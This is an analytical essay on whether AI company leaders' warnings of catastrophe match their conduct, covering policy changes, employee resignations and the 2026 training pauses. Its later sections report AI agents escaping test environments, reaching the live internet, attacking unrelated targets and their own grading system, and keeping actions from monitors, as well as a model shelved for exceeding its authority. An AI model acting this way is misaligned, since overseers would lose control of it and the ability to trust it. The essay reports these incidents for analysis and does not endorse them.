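Amodei and Altman have each named a condition under which they would not go ahead. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz complains that he does not explain how he would discover that he was wrong. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a comparable promise in *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay of 30 November 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), they would give up on superintelligence altogether if building it meant that people lost control of their own future. They were a little more specific than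 Amodei, proposing that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of several capability thresholds. The test at the first threshold would focus on whether people could still monitor the models. But they proposed this as a standard for the whole industry and did not say that OpenAI would stop at the thresholds unilaterally.

### What their employees say

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build systems that improve themselves, Mason reported. He claimed that the people building AI expect it might kill everyone by 2030. This is his impression of his colleagues, though he was well placed to form it. The same summer, more than 1,300 computer scientists called in a letter for the industry to slow down and the government to step in. Sanger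 and Volz describe the letter as a deliberate echo of Albert Einstein's to Franklin Roosevelt about atomic weapons.

Evan Hubinger may be the more useful example because he stayed. He leads Anthropic's alignment research even though he puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He probably thinks that safety research at the frontier lowers the risk, which would make his reasoning similar to Amodei's. Whatever his reasons, his case shows that someone can take the danger seriously and still take part.

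Vance's suspicion that the warnings are marketing is harder to dismiss when executives make them. Anthropic repeated the warnings in the prospectus it published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models might resist shutdown, and that new ones might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them. These statements don't prove that the company is sincere, even though it can face legal penalties for misleading investors, because lawyers list every danger they can think of to protect a company from lawsuits. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that he thought the company had played the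 danger down to seem as normal as possible. Altman's private email and Hubinger's public estimate are better evidence that some people in the industry believe what they say.

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-scale damage, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. He called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap", according to Quartz. In November his company, Anthropic, raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei may sincerely believe that the world needs Anthropic at the frontier, but that belief is worth a great deal of money to him, which is a reason to want better evidence for it than his word.

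### How competition has affected safety work

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangerous abilities, whereas testers of GPT-4 had been given several months. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. However, faster tests are a poor substitute for a longer testing period if testers need time to discover what to test for.

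OpenAI also rewrote its safety policy that month. It could now adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without adequate ones, on the reasoning that the extra risk Anthropic added would then be small. This reasoning is the fourth position, that one's own restraint would change little, adopted in advance as company policy. If several companies have such clauses, a single careless developer could allow all of them to weaken their safeguards.

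In February 2026 Anthropic removed a stronger commitment, its promise to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic promised to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports. Its new policy roughly matches the Oxford model of an AI race, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. The exception also makes the promise lapse in a close race, which is when the danger is greatest in most of the models.

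The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, asks a panel of independent experts to grade AI companies on safety. In its July 2025 index, no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta and xAI each received an overall D, although Musk, who runs xAI, has warned about AI for more than a decade. The grades are well over a year old and come from a campaign group, but they give little reason to think that a leader's warnings reliably predict a company's precautions.

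The companies' plans also commit them to the work they fear most. Amodei wrote in September that AI that helps build better AI could outrun people's ability to control it, and that developers should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". But Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that building this kind of AI is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. He put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, also makes building an automated AI researcher part of the company's first goal. OpenAI intends to work on alignment with that system's help and to find ways to keep people involved.

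### The pauses of 2026

By then both companies had also begun to hold some of their work back.

| 2026 | Company | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its newest models, for two weeks | Safety work after a model escaped its test environment |
| August | Anthropic | Riskier kinds of training, for several weeks | Better alignment and security |
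| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A model had gained limited access to the internet |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do |
| November to January | Anthropic | The start of main training for its next model, by at least six weeks | Stronger safeguards, with no incident behind the decision |

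*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had moved resources towards safety during the August pause. The September pause lasted only 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and blocked internet access before it resumed training.

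Outsiders could check only part of OpenAI's security overhaul. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations. They found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its main safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

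OpenAI shelved its flagship GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its authority, a decision Reuters reported at the end of September, citing the Wall Street Journal. This was less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because customers waited only weeks for a new model. OpenAI had released a successor, Astra 6.2, by 26 November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196*.

Between the two OpenAI pauses, Amodei published his call to slow down. He did not propose a halt, but he proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek an agreement that includes authoritarian states. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying those models to studying human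 psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

Altman promised to admit evaluators as well, and Musk and Hassabis expressed support. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would reduce misuse but do little about loss of control. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were part of a test inside OpenAI.

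In November, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News. It found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It also adopted a rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

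Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He supposed that six more generations of models would follow once AI could fully improve itself. If each wait delayed the next generation by its full length, the voluntary rule would add 84 days in all. A legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei says would make a large difference. By this estimate, Anthropic does less than a quarter of what its own chief executive thinks is needed, and wants everyone to be forced to do the rest. It may be doing even less than that, since it can keep using its previous models for the same research while it waits.

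### Whether incidents, regulation or fear caused the pauses

An escape or an intrusion prompted each of OpenAI's pauses, and the September pause ended when the company had made its repairs. A company worried only about lawsuits and embarrassment could have done the same, since OpenAI's agents had trespassed on other organisations' computers. But around ten days before the September incident, Altman had told employees that OpenAI was considering a slowdown and hoped others would join it, according to people who spoke to Mason anonymously. He presumably already had the July attack in mind, but slowing down goes further than making repairs.

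Amodei wrote that the July attack helped convince him of the danger of a catastrophe, even though it injured no one and did little economic damage. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. He worried that within six to twelve months, a group of more capable agents with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Someone who weighs the risk ought to react to evidence this way, by considering what more capable agents could do and not only how to improve security after the incident.

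No American law required any of these pauses, so regulation could have caused them only indirectly. The companies may have hoped to show that they could be trusted, or to influence the rules they expected. Anthropic would also lose less from a law than from waiting alone, because the law would slow its competitors too. That gives it a self-interested reason to ask for regulation, but a company that feared catastrophe and would lose too much by holding back alone would ask for the same thing, so the request is consistent with either motive.

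The strongest evidence that fear of catastrophe affects what AI companies do is Anthropic's delay in November, which Amodei said did not follow any incident. Sceptics give several reasons to doubt this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. Anthropic's October prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors, and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The company kept releasing products in the meantime, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading. Its share price rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index fund purchases may explain some of that. Anthropic also wanted to protect its models from theft, as an ordinary business would.

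Anthropic probably did delay something, since, as the same blog points out, a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk. It is less clear how much the company gave up. Six weeks is less than an eighth of the shorter period that Amodei says would help, and smaller-scale research continued throughout. His example of a larger sacrifice is Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June. He wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, Anthropic has sacrificed more for safety than OpenAI did with its 11 days, though the only estimate of how much comes from him.

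Competition seems to have shortened the pauses more than it prevented them. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost". Players in a trust game face the same difficulty, where each would hold back if it could expect the others to. Embedded evaluators could help by letting each company learn what the others do. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have let evaluators in but have not let them see everything an employee can, partly to protect trade secrets.

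### From companies to states

A government's restraint can achieve much more than a company's. If Anthropic stops, OpenAI and several others carry on. The United States government could slow all of them at once, because the leading companies are American and subject to its laws. The argument that somebody else will build it anyway is therefore a much better excuse for Amodei than for Trump. In Gan's model of three competing companies, a common rule reduced the chance of catastrophe far more than a company could by slowing down alone. Washington would still have to worry about China, but that is only one serious rival, and the two governments can negotiate a treaty.

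Amodei says that some of the coordination he wants among AI companies is "legally challenging" and needs government support, since the law generally forbids competitors to agree on how much to produce. Governments can remove that legal barrier, require tests, tax dangerous work or pay for safety research.

Governments also ought to care more than companies about the outcome. Shareholders can lose only their investment, whereas a government answers for the citizens who would die. By the American government's own method of valuing lives, the deaths of all Americans would be a loss of about $3,400 trillion, hundreds of times what any company is worth. But voters can't punish a president after an extinction, as they can for expensive electricity or lost jobs, so this accountability works only if people become worried in advance.

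Other differences make restraint harder for states. A company that loses the race may go bankrupt, but its engineers will find other work. Because a state cannot withdraw from the competition and may fear for its independence if it falls behind a military rival, a government could race harder than Amodei does even if it fully accepted his estimate of the danger. It may also find it awkward to restrain companies whose models its armed forces use and whose investments support its economy. As Michael Garcia described, technology executives who dislike a proposed policy can telephone the president.

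Governments also know much less than AI companies. Hubinger and Amodei see dangerous behaviour in their own models before anyone outside does, so the first position, that nobody in charge has considered the risk, could describe a president but not them. As of June 2025, most members of Congress did not believe the companies' claims to be working on superintelligence, according to an AI policy adviser in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide stop to such work. The companies' conduct does not help determine whether Trump has thought about the danger and dismissed it or never thought about it.

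The people who run AI companies are also an unusual group. Someone who thought AI was dangerous and wrong to build would probably not have founded a laboratory, and an employee who came to that view might resign, as Coxon did, so those who remain have largely found a reason to continue. Presidents and ministers reach office for reasons unrelated to AI. One who became convinced of the danger might react as Amodei did or as Coxon did, and the companies' record gives no way to estimate which is more likely.

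Yudkowsky and Soares report that the policymakers they meet in Washington often think the companies have AI under control, while people in the industry say that regulation will solve the problem. They cite the head of Google, who called the risk "pretty high" but thought that the higher it rose, the more likely humanity was to rally and prevent a catastrophe. They have campaigned on this subject for years and may remember the conversations that support their case better than those that don't. But the public record of late 2026 fits their account. Amodei wrote that the only way to ensure widespread compliance was to put the rules into law, while Trump's accord left the companies to check themselves with auditors they pay.

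Amodei has doubts about waiting for legislators. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him proposing that companies set standards together while laws are on their way, but the companies have already said they cannot safely wait for one another.

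Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* likens the fearful industry and the fearless governments to Oppenheimer and Truman. The comparison fits in one respect, since both presidents heard a warning from people who understood the technology and answered with a remark about the rival. But Oppenheimer's committee advised the government not to start work that needed Truman's order to go ahead, whereas Amodei is asking the government to slow down work that he directs himself.
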